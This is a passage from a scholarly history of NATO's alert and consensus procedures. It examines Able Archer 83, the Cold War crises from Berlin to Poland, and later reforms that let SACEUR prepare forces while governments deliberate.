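The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in his work on American nuclear alerts that leaders might not fully control what their forces did on alert, and that each side could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to strike. These concerns applied to NATO's system too, since one measure in the Simple Alert moved atomic weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

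Some of the slowness was intentional. Brown and colleagues reported that military experts saw NATO mainly as an organisation for preventing full-scale war. The experts described its alert system as a deliberate, step-by-step process that would show the Warsaw Pact that NATO's resolve was growing as the threat developed. On this view, jumping straight to full mobilisation would have given up the chance to stop at an earlier stage.

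But consensus could restrain only what the allies did together. The United States or West Germany could start preparing alone, and Soviet planners might have found that as alarming as a formal NATO alert. Such preparations reduced the harm from the Council's delay, but they also limited the protection that consensus offered.

Others thought an early alert could prevent a war. Brown and colleagues proposed extending their model to a Pact that would mobilise, then attack if NATO failed to respond, or treat the mobilisation as an exercise if NATO responded. Against such an opponent, the most reluctant ally could, by delaying the alert, cause the war it hoped to avoid. If the alert did prevent an attack, critics could call it a false alarm.

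This makes past alerts poor evidence for either side. When a government mobilises and no attack follows, it usually cannot tell whether it deterred an attack or none was planned, but its voters have still had to bear the disruption.

### Able Archer 83

Brown and colleagues suggested a way to avoid choosing between mobilising and waiting. SACEUR could start an exercise and let it become a real mobilisation if intelligence continued to point to an attack. The Soviet Union had used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968, so its leaders had reason to wonder about NATO's exercises. Some people believe that one of NATO's exercises nearly started a nuclear war.

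The exercise Able Archer 83 ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner two months earlier, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. NATO staff at their command posts practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet forces had already crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) traces the claim of a near-war mainly to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky said he had seen urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that treated an alert at American bases as a possible preparation for a nuclear first strike. He linked them to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project for detecting a surprise attack. In 1990 an intelligence board advising the US President concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have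 been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

Some Soviet forces did raise their readiness. Activity increased at air bases in East Germany and Poland, and crews at some missile sites held launch drills. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the change and told American forces not to match it. If the Soviet moves came from fear, he may have kept each side's precautions from prompting more by the other. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had also shown restraint by dismissing a satellite warning of an American missile launch as false, and neither man had needed anyone else to agree.

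Miles argues that Soviet leaders never feared that Able Archer was a real attack. East German military intelligence knew the exercise's script beforehand and stated that it did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report on the whole autumn series covered Able Archer in little more than a page. RYaN was still a research project, and its makers did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Soviet leadership's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business.

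His best evidence is that the Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons. A government that expected a real attack under cover of the exercise would hardly have relaxed at that moment.

The other side also has evidence from the East. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified records, has released a speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, and warnings among the Soviet leadership about NATO's exercises. The Archive says these and other records confirm that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a first strike "to varying degrees". In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) reported on documents that the US State Department's historians had just released, and wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had come closer to nuclear war than historians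 had realised.

American records alone cannot settle the matter because, as Miles points out, they show what Americans believed about Soviet fears. His own case also has gaps, since the KGB's archives have never been generally open to researchers and many of his witnesses were former Soviet officials with reason to present themselves as calm. The evidence from 9 November makes a planned pre-emptive strike very doubtful. It is less decisive about whether some officers and intelligence officials were frightened, a possibility the Archive's careful wording would allow.

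Either way, Able Archer is a limited guide to how Moscow would have reacted to a real alert. The Pact knew from its own intelligence that NATO was holding an exercise. The White House had kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of it to show that it was only a rehearsal, and SACEUR did not take part. In a real crisis, these people would have been visibly at work.

A real alert would also have produced many of the signs that RYaN's designers wanted to detect. Their list included large troop movements with commandeered civilian equipment, checks on fallout shelters and unusual activity around the White House. NATO's Reinforced Alert provided for requisitioning and for preparations to evacuate some areas. Even if Soviet leaders stayed calm in November 1983, they might not have if several Western countries had taken such steps at once.

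### A procedure left vague on purpose

NATO had written rules for approving alerts, but it never fully settled how it would decide to use nuclear weapons. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of the question, the allies kept the process vague to avoid exposing their divisions. They assumed that if war came, political authority to carry out their plans would follow automatically, and they believed that questioning this assumption in public would weaken deterrence.

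In May 1962 the allies agreed on the Athens Guidelines, which set out when they would consult one another before using nuclear weapons. There might be almost no time to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack. The allies expected to consult after a large conventional attack, and they promised to do so in the Council if the aggression was smaller or more ambiguous. The guidelines did not specify how the Council would reach a decision. Two months later General Maxwell Taylor, a senior adviser to President Kennedy, told him that nobody had ever officially defined the exact procedures.

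Several people proposed faster alternatives to consensus. In 1962 NATO's Secretary General, Dirk Stikker, suggested weighted voting or a smaller group of deciding states, but the United States accepted neither. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that all 15 allies agree policy by consensus in peacetime, but that five of them decide by majority in war. Using the earlier three-day averages, getting three votes out of five would take a little over two days. But the plan would have allowed three countries without nuclear weapons to outvote the United States and Britain on the use of American and British bombs.

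Secretary General Manlio Brosio tried to clarify the process in 1968 by sending member governments a questionnaire. He asked who could start consultations, who would make the final decision and whether the allies should try to reach a common view. The Americans chose not to answer. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Brosio in February 1969 that detailed procedures could paralyse the alliance and might tempt Moscow to test its unity.

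Laird assumes that vague procedures kept the Soviet Union uncertain. In early 1983 the KGB sent its stations an account of how NATO would consult over nuclear weapons, and according to the history, Soviet knowledge of the procedures was mostly accurate. But the KGB badly misjudged NATO's intentions, expecting the alliance to be the aggressor. The vagueness hid little, though more detailed procedures might not have corrected that mistake.

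It was more useful inside the alliance, where governments wanted different things. West Germany wanted to be consulted because nuclear weapons might explode on its territory. But it also wanted a quick decision, because delay could let the fighting spread across the country. It therefore saw some advantage in leaving the authority with Washington. In the mid-1950s some Danish officials were wary of having any influence. They feared that if the public knew Denmark had a say, the government would come under strong pressure to oppose the use of nuclear weapons.

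The allies therefore settled on consultation without a collective decision, in effect giving up on agreement among all for the decision that allowed the least time and had the greatest consequences. They could express their views, and after 1968 the views of the countries most directly affected carried "special weight", but the government that owned the weapons would decide. The American representative, Donald Rumsfeld, told a NATO meeting in May 1974 that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view.

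An American president could release American warheads without Dutch consent, but he could not call up Dutch reservists or requisition Belgian trains. Consensus on alerts was slow partly because each government controlled the people and equipment that an alert would use. A majority vote in the Council would not by itself have mobilised a reluctant country's army.

The wish to avoid awkward questions also affected NATO's exercises. Able Archer 83 was purely military, with no part for the alliance's political authorities. In some other exercises, officials stood in for the people who would have made the decisions in a real crisis. An American assessment of WINTEX-77, a large exercise in 1977, found that players tended to skip over the decisions involved in "getting 15 nations simultaneously to go to war". Those would have been the slow decisions, so the exercises gave NATO little idea of how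 long its governments would need.

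## What did the allies do when warnings came?

Real crises are better evidence of how governments behaved than exercises that left governments out. Between 1961 and 1981 the allies had at least five warnings serious enough for officials to consider an alert, over West Berlin, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, the Middle East and Poland. There is no clear sign that member governments approved a Simple Alert in any of them, and slow decisions in the Council were seldom the main reason.

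### Berlin, 1961 to 1962

West Berlin lay inside East Germany, and its American, British and French garrisons depended on road, rail and air routes through Soviet-controlled territory. At the end of 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened the three powers' rights there. They first responded outside NATO, setting up a secret planning staff called LIVE OAK in April 1959. SHAPE's historian, Pedlow, explains in *Military Planning for Berlin Emergency (1961-1968)* that the three powers wanted a way to respond to a blockade without another airlift like the one in 1948.

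The other allies knew something about the Berlin planning. According to NATO's guide to the same files, the French representative presented the three powers' views to the Council on 2 April 1959, two days before those powers created the LIVE OAK staff, and the British representative did so again in September 1960. General Lauris Norstad, who headed LIVE OAK, was also SACEUR and the commander of American forces in Europe, as NATO notes. He answered to three governments for the Berlin plans, to all 15 allies for NATO's forces and to Washington for American forces.

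Khrushchev renewed his threats in June 1961, and on 13 August East Germany closed the border through Berlin. A week later President Kennedy, who did not need the Council's approval, sent about 1,500 American soldiers along the motorway to West Berlin to show that the route was still open.

The allies agreed to strengthen their conventional forces, and the Council told NATO's military staff to prepare plans of their own, which became the BERCON series. *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1962), a NATO letter of 30 March, described the series as a "catalog of military measures" to show determination and impress on Moscow the danger of general war. The plans included ground and air operations along the routes to Berlin and possibly the use of a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. NATO's Atlantic commander had a matching set for putting pressure on Soviet shipping and other maritime interests around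 the world. NATO would turn to these plans if LIVE OAK's failed.

The three powers could decide on a first probe towards Berlin by themselves, and under the alert study of October 1962 SACEUR would only then ask the governments for a Simple Alert. A small convoy could have met Soviet troops while most of NATO was still at peacetime readiness. If each government took three days on average to decide, as in the earlier illustration, three governments would need five and a half days to agree and 15 would need ten. The probe could have set out four or five days before the alert.

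LIVE OAK saved time by leaving most of the allies out of the first decision. But those allies would have shared the consequences if the convoy had started a war. Pedlow notes that the two sets of plans sometimes caused tension when they came up for political approval. West Germany, the country most exposed, joined LIVE OAK in 1961.

The Soviet Union never imposed a full blockade, so the three powers did not send the probe and SACEUR did not have to make the request. The Council did not take note of the plan for matching alerts to a Berlin crisis until 17 months after Khrushchev renewed his threats, when the crisis had nearly passed.

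### Cuba and the European alert, October 1962

Historians are broadly right that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, urged Norstad not to alert NATO's forces during the Cuban missile crisis, and that Norstad held back, but they often give Macmillan too much of the credit.

Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. General Norstad was in London that day on a farewell visit. Macmillan, the prime minister, told him that "mobilisation had sometimes caused war", and Twigge and Scott (2000) write in *The Other Other Missiles of October* that this reinforced Norstad's existing preference for limited preparations. According to *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Macmillan strongly opposed any action in Europe that might repeat August 1914, and Norstad shared his concerns. Macmillan therefore had little need to restrain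 Norstad.

In *Telegram 221822Z to Supreme Allied Commander, Europe, October 22*, Kennedy acknowledged that the blockade put Norstad in a difficult position. He thought Moscow wanted to split the alliance and hoped that Norstad's "persuasive voice" would win over the allies. Norstad put American forces in Europe on a low level of readiness. Washington reportedly pressed him to go further by issuing ammunition and dispersing nuclear bombers, but he reportedly refused as long as the crisis stayed in the Caribbean. If so, the pressure for a stronger alert came from his American superiors, and he used the discretion they had left him.

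Individual allies quietly took precautions. According to the University of Toronto's *October 30 (NATO's Role)*, the Canadian Air Division in Europe still had "additional precautions" in place on 30 October, a week after first reporting them.

The British government tried to get ready without being seen to do so. The National Archives' *The Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes a defence ministry file in which Macmillan ruled out "any overt preparatory steps such as mobilisation". At 11:00 on Saturday 27 October, he met the head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Thomas Pike, and said he wanted Bomber Command ready to act but not alerted. Pike then told its commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, to be "on the alert" and to keep his key people on station. At 13:00 the command's headquarters ordered Alert Condition 3, which stayed in force until 5 November.

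Within two hours, Macmillan's instruction not to alert the bomber force had become a low stage of alert. Scott Sagan tentatively concluded that Macmillan and other senior civilians did not fully know what the force was doing. Twigge and Scott disagree, because the records show that Pike spoke to Cross straight after seeing Macmillan, and because Cross was allowed to order Alert Condition 3 without asking any politician. They have the better evidence on the question of authority, but it is harder to say whether Macmillan would have recognised the alert as what he had asked for.

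Cross could do a good deal without attracting notice. His force included 60 Thor missiles, which Britain and the United States controlled jointly, outside SACEUR's command. Bomber Command made 59 of them ready by telephone. On 29 October most stations were told to double the number of armed bombers that could take off at short notice. But Cross later said that he had everything prepared to bring three-quarters of his aircraft to readiness and dared not give the order, because he feared how it would affect the negotiations if it became known. He also had to consider how the preparations would look to Moscow, though this mattered little for the missiles, which were already on their launch sites.

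Macmillan objected to mobilisation in Europe but supported American mobilisation for an invasion of Cuba as a way to pressure Khrushchev. By 24 October, however, he was advising Kennedy to use diplomacy.

The British chiefs of staff expected Washington to tell them before it attacked Cuba, but thought this might mean "information rather than consultation". Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, made the same point to ministers that Saturday. If Macmillan asked for more time at the last moment, Caccia warned, Kennedy would conclude that Britain wanted to "chicken out", and events would go ahead anyway. But Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had promised to consult Britain, France and West Germany before any decision. He never had to keep that promise, because Khrushchev agreed on Sunday to remove the missiles.

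### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubcek became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and began to relax censorship and party control. The Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded on the night of 20 August. NATO had months of warning that an invasion was possible, but almost no warning that it would happen.

American intelligence noticed Soviet troops gathering near the Czechoslovak border in March 1968. On 9 May it reported other Soviet troops moving towards the country from southern Poland and counted 39 Soviet divisions available for an intervention. According to the CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, analysts took this as "saber-rattling" meant to slow Czechoslovakia's reforms.

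Eugene Rostow, the third-ranking official at the US State Department, wanted to act on the warning. His *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Rostow)* (1968) proposed on 10 May that Washington privately warn Moscow, consult the allies intensively and have NATO's military side "be prepared to go on an alert". He argued that the Russians must still be hesitating and that a signal would come too late once they had crossed the border. His superior, Nicholas Katzenbach, wrote the next day that he strongly disagreed with both the analysis and the recommendations, and Rusk sided with Katzenbach.

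That is the clearest proposal for a NATO alert before the invasion. Two men in Washington rejected it within a day, so the other allies had no chance to delay it.

Soviet records later supported part of Rostow's argument. Mastny (2005), in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, shows that the Soviet leaders could not make up their minds on 2 and 3 July, and that on 19 July the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still feared an invasion might provoke a conflict with the West. His foreign minister assured him that there was no danger of a large war. A Western alert might have strengthened Brezhnev's doubts, but it might also have supported the Soviet claim that NATO was behind the unrest, a claim Moscow was already trying to prove with a planted cache of American weapons.

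### The last weeks before the invasion

The signs grew much stronger in July. Soviet forces held a supply exercise from 23 July to 10 August in which they recalled reservists and took over civilian transport from Latvia to Ukraine. CIA analysts considered this the most ominous of the summer's exercises. By the beginning of August they judged that the Soviet high command had finished enough preparations to intervene whenever its political leaders chose. An American satellite was photographing the area at the time, but nobody recovered the film until after the invasion. The film showed Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones.

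On 25 July the chairman of NATO's Military Committee said that Soviet forces were well placed to intervene and that NATO would probably get no advance warning if they did. The Political Committee correctly saw no sign of an attack on NATO itself. Its experts reasoned, sensibly, that preparations against the West would have looked different. On 19 August, the day after Moscow gave the final order, SHAPE reported that Soviet forces could still intervene at short notice, but the best political judgement at headquarters was that they would not.

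No intelligence service could have reported a firm Soviet decision much earlier, because the Soviet leadership had not yet made one. By Mastny's account, it resolved on 6 August to invade unless Prague changed course, and confirmed the decision on 18 August. NATO had two days between the final order and the invasion, but 26 days from the Military Committee chairman's assessment. Waiting to learn what the Soviet Union intended therefore left governments far less time than preparing for what it was able to do.

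The allies used those weeks to avoid giving offence, moving American and West German troops away from the Czechoslovak border. Jacob Beam, the American ambassador in Prague, later recalled that Western governments thought restraint was least likely to provoke an invasion, and so had no plans ready for one. Mastny considers this their crucial mistake. They believed that the Soviet decision depended on how the West behaved, when it depended mainly on what happened in Prague.

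There was also little they could have done for Czechoslovakia. A month before the invasion, William Lemnitzer, an army officer on the staff of the US National Security Council, reviewed the military options. Stout (2014), in *Current Military Plans Do Not Apply*, quotes his finding that these were "quite slim" for the United States alone and "even less" with allies. (SACEUR at the time was a different man, General Lyman Lemnitzer.)

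### The night of 20 August and after

NATO headquarters learned of the invasion from the news agencies. Three of the alliance's top officials were on holiday, one of them on a boat without a radio. Staff who handled intercepted Soviet messages had been slow to pass them on because they saw no urgency. The next day, the headquarters' Situation Center still relied almost entirely on the Associated Press. The one exception was a report that Soviet aircraft had buzzed three radar stations in West Germany.

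The armies were better prepared. Mastny found that many local commanders took precautions on their own initiative, and that West Germany, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands had key commanders on duty and troops ready for combat. American units in Germany could leave their barracks in two hours, though they were at their usual 80 per cent strength. Much of the Greek army was on a war footing because it happened to be taking part in a large exercise.

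The allies did not then declare a formal alert. Beam remembered that their first thought was to limit the military repercussions, and that an early message told NATO to be vigilant but not to go on general alert. A Danish general on the Military Committee objected that the Soviets would find it inexplicable if NATO did nothing visible. It is unclear whether Lyman Lemnitzer had asked for more than he got. Beam's account shows that NATO's military was told to hold back, but not that the Council refused a request.

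The decision not to alert looks reasonable on the evidence available that night. The Soviet ambassador had told President Johnson that the troops were not marching against NATO, and the invaders kept well back from the West German border. Lemnitzer later concluded that an attack on NATO would have produced at least some warning.

The allies had failed to believe a true warning about Czechoslovakia. Within three months of the invasion they had also received several warnings about Romania, at least two of them false. Romania had taken no part in the invasion and had publicly condemned it. In September an American report that Soviet troops might be about to move against Romania led to an emergency session of the Military Committee. The British had seen no suspicious movements near Romania's border with Bulgaria, and the European allies generally did not share Washington's concern. On 19 November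 Dutch intelligence reported that 150,000 Soviet, Polish and Hungarian troops would invade four days later, at four in the morning, but no invasion took place.

### What the allies concluded about 1968

The Council agreed a draft report for ministers on 2 October, six weeks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the governments still had to confirm it. In NATO's *Political Implications of the Czechoslovakia Crisis* (1968), the ambassadors accepted that an occupation had been a clear possibility all summer, but wrote that no ally knew of the decision to invade until the invasion began. They believed the decision was made no earlier than the weekend of 16 to 18 August.

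The ambassadors concluded that the Defence Planning Committee should re-examine NATO's military preparedness and that the alliance should study how it managed crises. They also thought it desirable for the allies to discuss in advance what attitude they would take if Moscow put pressure on Romania, Yugoslavia, Albania or perhaps Austria. That would at least have allowed them to have some of the argument before the next crisis. On 16 November, 12 weeks after the tanks reached Prague, the foreign ministers publicly warned Moscow against further interventions.

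The military's first reaction was that NATO should plan only around what the Soviet Union could do and stop guessing what it intended. Mastny objects that estimates of capability can also be wrong. Following this rule would also have been expensive, because Soviet forces had for weeks been able to invade, and the alliance would have spent much of the summer on alert.

The harshest criticism of the allies' caution came from the Assembly of Western European Union, a body of parliamentarians from seven West European countries. In *European security in the aftermath of the invasion of Czechoslovakia*, a report for the Assembly's defence committee, Wingfield Digby (1969) wrote that the desire to avoid provocation in a crisis was "very strong in the democratic countries of NATO". He doubted that, as tension rose, governments would send troops back to Germany from Britain or the United States before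 it was too late. Given the speed of the Soviet operation, he also questioned whether heavy reinforcements would arrive in time to matter even if governments tried to send them.

He proposed keeping the troops in Germany all along, so that nobody would have to make a provocative decision to move them. Britain had withdrawn a brigade of 5,000 men early in 1968, and he wanted it back. He also wanted SHAPE to study every form another Soviet surprise might take, and NATO to supply political guidance "in advance" for each one.

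The argument about stationing is strong because a brigade already in Germany needs no alert to get there, but the evidence from Czechoslovakia is weaker than he made it sound. The allies held back in August 1968 partly because they judged, correctly, that nobody was about to attack them. They might have been just as cautious with Soviet divisions facing West Germany, but the crisis could not show whether they would have been.

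### The American alert of October 1973

In 1973 the allies complained that a decision had been made too quickly. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, and by the last week of the war Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army. At about 10 p.m. Washington time on 24 October, the White House received a message from Brezhnev. He proposed a joint Soviet-American force to impose the ceasefire and said that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone. American intelligence already knew that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert.

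Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a few others in the White House. President Nixon did not attend. Before midnight, which was before dawn in Brussels, they had ordered American forces around the world, including those in Europe, to a higher state of readiness called DEFCON 3. Kissinger told the British ambassador about the order in the early hours, and the Council learned of it later that day.

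Several European governments were angry that nobody had consulted them before American bases on their soil went on alert over a war in which most of them had tried not to take sides. Kissinger said there had been no time. He also resented most of the allies' refusal to help the American airlift of arms to Israel. Fifteen governments could not have agreed on anything in two hours, but Washington could have telephoned the main host countries before the order went out.

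General Andrew Goodpaster, the SACEUR, also commanded the American forces in Europe. He could raise their readiness on Washington's order while the rest of his NATO command stayed as it was. Soviet observers would then have seen a large part of the alliance's best-prepared forces on alert, though the alliance had made no decision.

Moscow did not send troops, and the United Nations Security Council agreed on 25 October to a force that excluded both superpowers. Washington soon began to relax the alert. Whether the alert had deterred Moscow is still uncertain, since Brezhnev may never have meant to intervene. In June 1974 the allies declared in Ottawa that they would keep one another fully informed and consult in good time, but this did not limit what the United States could do with its own forces.

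### Poland, 1980 to 1981

The independent trade union Solidarity grew out of strikes in Poland in the summer of 1980, and Western governments soon feared a repeat of the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. This time Kuklinski, the Polish staff officer, was secretly working for the CIA. In early December he told the agency that 18 Warsaw Pact divisions were due to enter Poland under cover of an exercise and would be ready by 8 December.

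On 3 December President Carter warned Moscow publicly and also wrote to Brezhnev. The United States moved radar aircraft to West Germany to better monitor military activity farther east. NATO's defence and foreign ministers met in Brussels between 9 and 12 December and declared that an intervention would fundamentally change the international situation and compel the allies to react.

The ministers had a common position nine days after Carter's statement. Those nine days are a poor measure of how fast they could have decided on an alert, because their regular winter meetings were already due that week and a government can warn Moscow much more easily than it can call up its reservists. It remains uncertain whether SACEUR, General Bernard Rogers, asked the governments for any alert measures.

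The Soviet leaders did not invade. They had met their Warsaw Pact allies in Moscow on 5 December and decided to give the Polish government more time. The Western warnings may have contributed, though the prospect of Polish resistance and the cost of the war in Afghanistan were also good reasons to wait. Unlike in 1968, the NATO allies had at least discussed in advance what they would do.

Much of the allies' earlier planning had assumed a Soviet invasion of Poland, and they had found it easier to agree on a response to that. Instead, on 13 December 1981 the Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law with his own troops and police. Kuklinski had passed the plans for this to the CIA before he fled Poland that November, yet Western governments were still surprised. NATO's foreign ministers held a special meeting on 11 January 1982, 29 days after martial law began. They condemned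 the crackdown and Soviet support for it, but the allies disagreed for months about economic sanctions.

### Comparing the five crises

None of these warnings was followed by an attack on NATO, so the crises cannot show how much harm a delay would have done. They also don't provide a reliable measure of the Council lag, because there is no clear case in which SACEUR asked all the governments for an alert stage and waited for their answer. The 1975 estimate of eight to ten days was never tested against a real request.

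The absence of requests is hard to interpret. Norstad seems to have thought an alert unwise in 1962. Another commander might have wanted one but not asked because he expected several governments to object. In that case the need for consensus would have prevented the alert without the Council discussing it, and the records would look much the same.

The governments consistently preferred steps they could take alone, and in Europe they usually preferred steps that Moscow would not notice or find alarming. Bomber Command needed two hours in 1962 and the White House about two in 1973, while in 1968 local commanders raised their readiness without waiting for NATO. These measures were quick because a single government or commander could order them. None tested the large, visible and disruptive measures, such as a general call-up of reservists, for which the allies would have needed one another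 most.

NATO avoided an alert in 1962 and 1968, and the United States ordered one in 1973. NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not go to war in any of those years, so the record doesn't show whether caution or firmness was safer.

| Crisis | What the allies knew, and when | Who sought an alert | Who decided | Time taken | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1961–62 | Open Soviet threats from June 1961; border closed on 13 August | Nobody during the crisis; SACEUR would have asked once the three powers chose to send a probe | The three powers for a probe; all governments for a Simple Alert | 17 months to a plan for alerts | Strengthened forces and wrote plans; no probe |
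| Cuba, October 1962 | Britain briefed on 21 October; public announcement on 22 October | Washington reportedly pressed Norstad for further steps | Norstad for American forces in Europe; national authorities for their own | Two hours for Britain's bomber force on 27 October | Quiet national precautions |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Troop movements from March; forces ready by early August; final Soviet order on 18 August | Rostow, on 10 May; unclear whether Lemnitzer did | Katzenbach and Rusk rejected Rostow's proposal | One day | Local precautions; vigilance but no general alert |
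| Middle East, October 1973 | Brezhnev's message on the evening of 24 October | Senior American officials | The same officials, without consulting the allies | About two hours | American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3 |
| Poland, 1980–81 | Invasion plans in early December 1980; martial law plans before December 1981 | Uncertain whether Rogers did | Ministers agreed on political warnings | Nine days to a joint warning in 1980; 29 days to a special meeting after martial law | Public warnings and radar aircraft in 1980; condemnation and disputed sanctions after martial law |

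## What has NATO done to shorten the gap, and how does it decide now?

NATO still decides by consensus. It has tried to save time by making more decisions before a crisis begins, and by letting commanders or willing allies start work while the other governments are still deciding. The alliance has rarely needed these measures, so most are hard to judge, but it used several at the same time when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

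### Smaller requests and rehearsals

During the Cold War, SACEUR could ask for single alert measures instead of a whole stage, which gave a reluctant government less to object to. In the 1975 model, mobilising on day 7 made sense only if the probability of attack was at least 52 per cent. Suppose that a single measure, such as fully manning a headquarters, offered a quarter of the gain in readiness but did only a tenth of the harm if the alarm was false. The same formula would then put the threshold at 30 per cent:

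0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 1.1) = 30%

Governments gave up little control this way because each still decided on every measure, but they had more decisions to make. If SACEUR had needed to ask 15 governments separately for all 20 early measures on his 1963 list, he would have needed 300 answers. There is no clear record of him using this approach in a crisis, so nobody knows how much time it would have saved.

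NATO also rehearsed decisions, first in the autumn FALLEX exercises and later in the WINTEX series. Governments give up almost no control in a rehearsal, and it can reveal a legal problem while there is time to solve it. During FALLEX 66, 33 West German parliamentarians went into the government's bunker near Bonn to practise working as a small emergency parliament. In 1968, West Germany amended its constitution to create such a body. The amendments also let the government apply certain emergency laws on the basis of an allied decision without first holding a vote in parliament, although parliament could cancel the measures afterwards.

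Rehearsals carried political risks. After FALLEX 62, the magazine Der Spiegel reported that NATO considered West Germany's forces only conditionally ready for defence. The authorities arrested its publisher and several journalists, and the defence minister lost his post in the scandal that followed. In 1989 the West German government reportedly broke off its part in WINTEX when the script included further nuclear strikes, some of them on German soil. That was useful to know in peacetime, but it also suggests that practice would not always have led to faster approval. Players also tended to skip the slowest decisions, as in WINTEX-77.

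The Cold War remedy with the best record was for individual allies to act before the Council decided, as they did in the crises of 1962, 1968 and 1973. This left the other allies with no say in steps that might have drawn them into a war.

### The dispute over Turkey in 2003

In January 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and asked NATO to plan for the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. The proposals included radar aircraft, Patriot air-defence missiles and units trained to deal with chemical and biological weapons. France, Germany and Belgium were unwilling to start planning, arguing that it would treat war as certain while United Nations inspectors were still working in Iraq.

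On 6 February the Secretary General, George Robertson, put the proposal under the silence procedure, with a deadline on the morning of 10 February. The three governments broke silence. Turkey then became the first ally to formally request consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, which allows any ally to bring a threat to its security before the others.

Robertson moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. Germany and Belgium dropped their objections on 16 February, after the allies agreed on wording that limited the decision to Turkey's defence and left open what NATO or the United Nations might decide later. The committee approved the deployments on 19 February, and radar aircraft reached Turkey before the end of the month.

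Agreement took ten days from the start of the silence procedure and about a month from the American request. All the governments knew what Washington was preparing, but three objected because they thought that planning for the consequences would make the war more likely. Their objections, rather than slow ministries or poor intelligence, caused the delay. They were trying to restrain an ally, whereas the fear in 1962 had been of provoking Moscow.

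Changing committees excluded only one of the 19 governments from the decision. It worked because the other two objectors preferred a compromise to blocking the plan without France. It also did serious political damage, because it left a founding member out of a decision about another ally's defence. NATO can no longer repeat the move, because the committee no longer exists and France rejoined the military structure in 2009.

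Meanwhile, the Netherlands had arranged to send its own Patriot batteries to Turkey. Germany was providing the missiles for them while it objected to NATO planning for the same purpose.

In the same decade NATO replaced its rising stages of alert with the Crisis Response System. Staff would draw up a range of preventive options and response measures beforehand, and the allies could choose those that suited the crisis. This was close to what the Norwegian and Dutch ambassadors had wanted in 1962. The system saves drafting time and lets governments agree on a modest step without accepting a general move towards war. But it is of little help when allies disagree about whether to take any measures at all, as they had over Turkey.

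### Preparing while governments deliberate

When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO was organised for distant operations such as the one in Afghanistan. Ruiz Palmer and Simón (2026), in *Rebalancing NATO's Command*, trace the problem to a 2012 reorganisation that left the regional headquarters without the land, air and naval commands they would need to direct a large war in Europe. The allies responded to the seizure by enlarging the NATO Response Force, a pool of troops at high readiness, and creating a smaller "spearhead" force within it.

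They also gave SACEUR more freedom to get these troops ready. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg announced in *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning* (June 2015) that SACEUR could now "alert, stage and prepare" troops so that they could leave as soon as the political decision came. Until then, Stars and Stripes reported, he had to go through a cumbersome approval process even to stage them, or assemble them for departure. Sending the spearhead force anywhere still required political approval.

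The change lets preparation overlap with the governments' discussion. Before 2015 the delays added up:

days until arrival = decision + preparation + travel

If preparation starts at the same time as the discussion, only the longer of the two counts:

days until arrival = longer of (decision, preparation) + travel

In a hypothetical case, the governments take six days to decide, the troops need five days to get ready, and the journey takes four. The old method takes 15 days because preparation starts after the decision, while the new one takes 10 because the troops prepare while the governments decide. If the governments decide in one day, the old method takes 10 days and the new one takes nine. The authority therefore saves the most time when the Council is slow, but never more than the preparation time.

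Governments still decide whether to deploy, so they formally give up little control. But they might find it harder to refuse once a brigade is waiting beside its aircraft, and Moscow could also see the brigade.

In 2020 the allies went further and approved a classified concept for deterring and defending against Russia and terrorist groups, called "Deterrence and Defence of the Euro-Atlantic Area" (DDA). Covington, an adviser to SACEUR who helped design the concept, explains the reasoning in *NATO's Concept for Deterrence and Defence of the Euro-Atlantic Area (DDA)*. Since 1991 NATO had developed its objectives, plans and forces separately for each crisis, during the crisis. The concept's designers thought this was too slow against Russia and wanted to settle objectives, plans and forces in peacetime.

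One part of the concept, SACEUR's Strategic Directive, covers peacetime activities such as patrols, surveillance and exercises. *Understanding NATO's Concept for Deterrence and Defense of the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Monaghan, Elgin and Moller, 2024) reports that the directive allows SACEUR to deploy elements of the Response Force in peacetime without the Council's approval. General James Everard, a former deputy SACEUR, told the British parliament that allies could simply empower SACEUR under the directive "to get on with it".

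Monaghan and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when in their view SACEUR could count on earmarked forces as the alert level changed. This overstates how reliable the Cold War system was. In 1962 national reservations left Norstad, then SACEUR, unsure which measures he would get. The directive may give today's SACEUR more freedom in this respect, though over a much smaller force.

### The warnings of 2021

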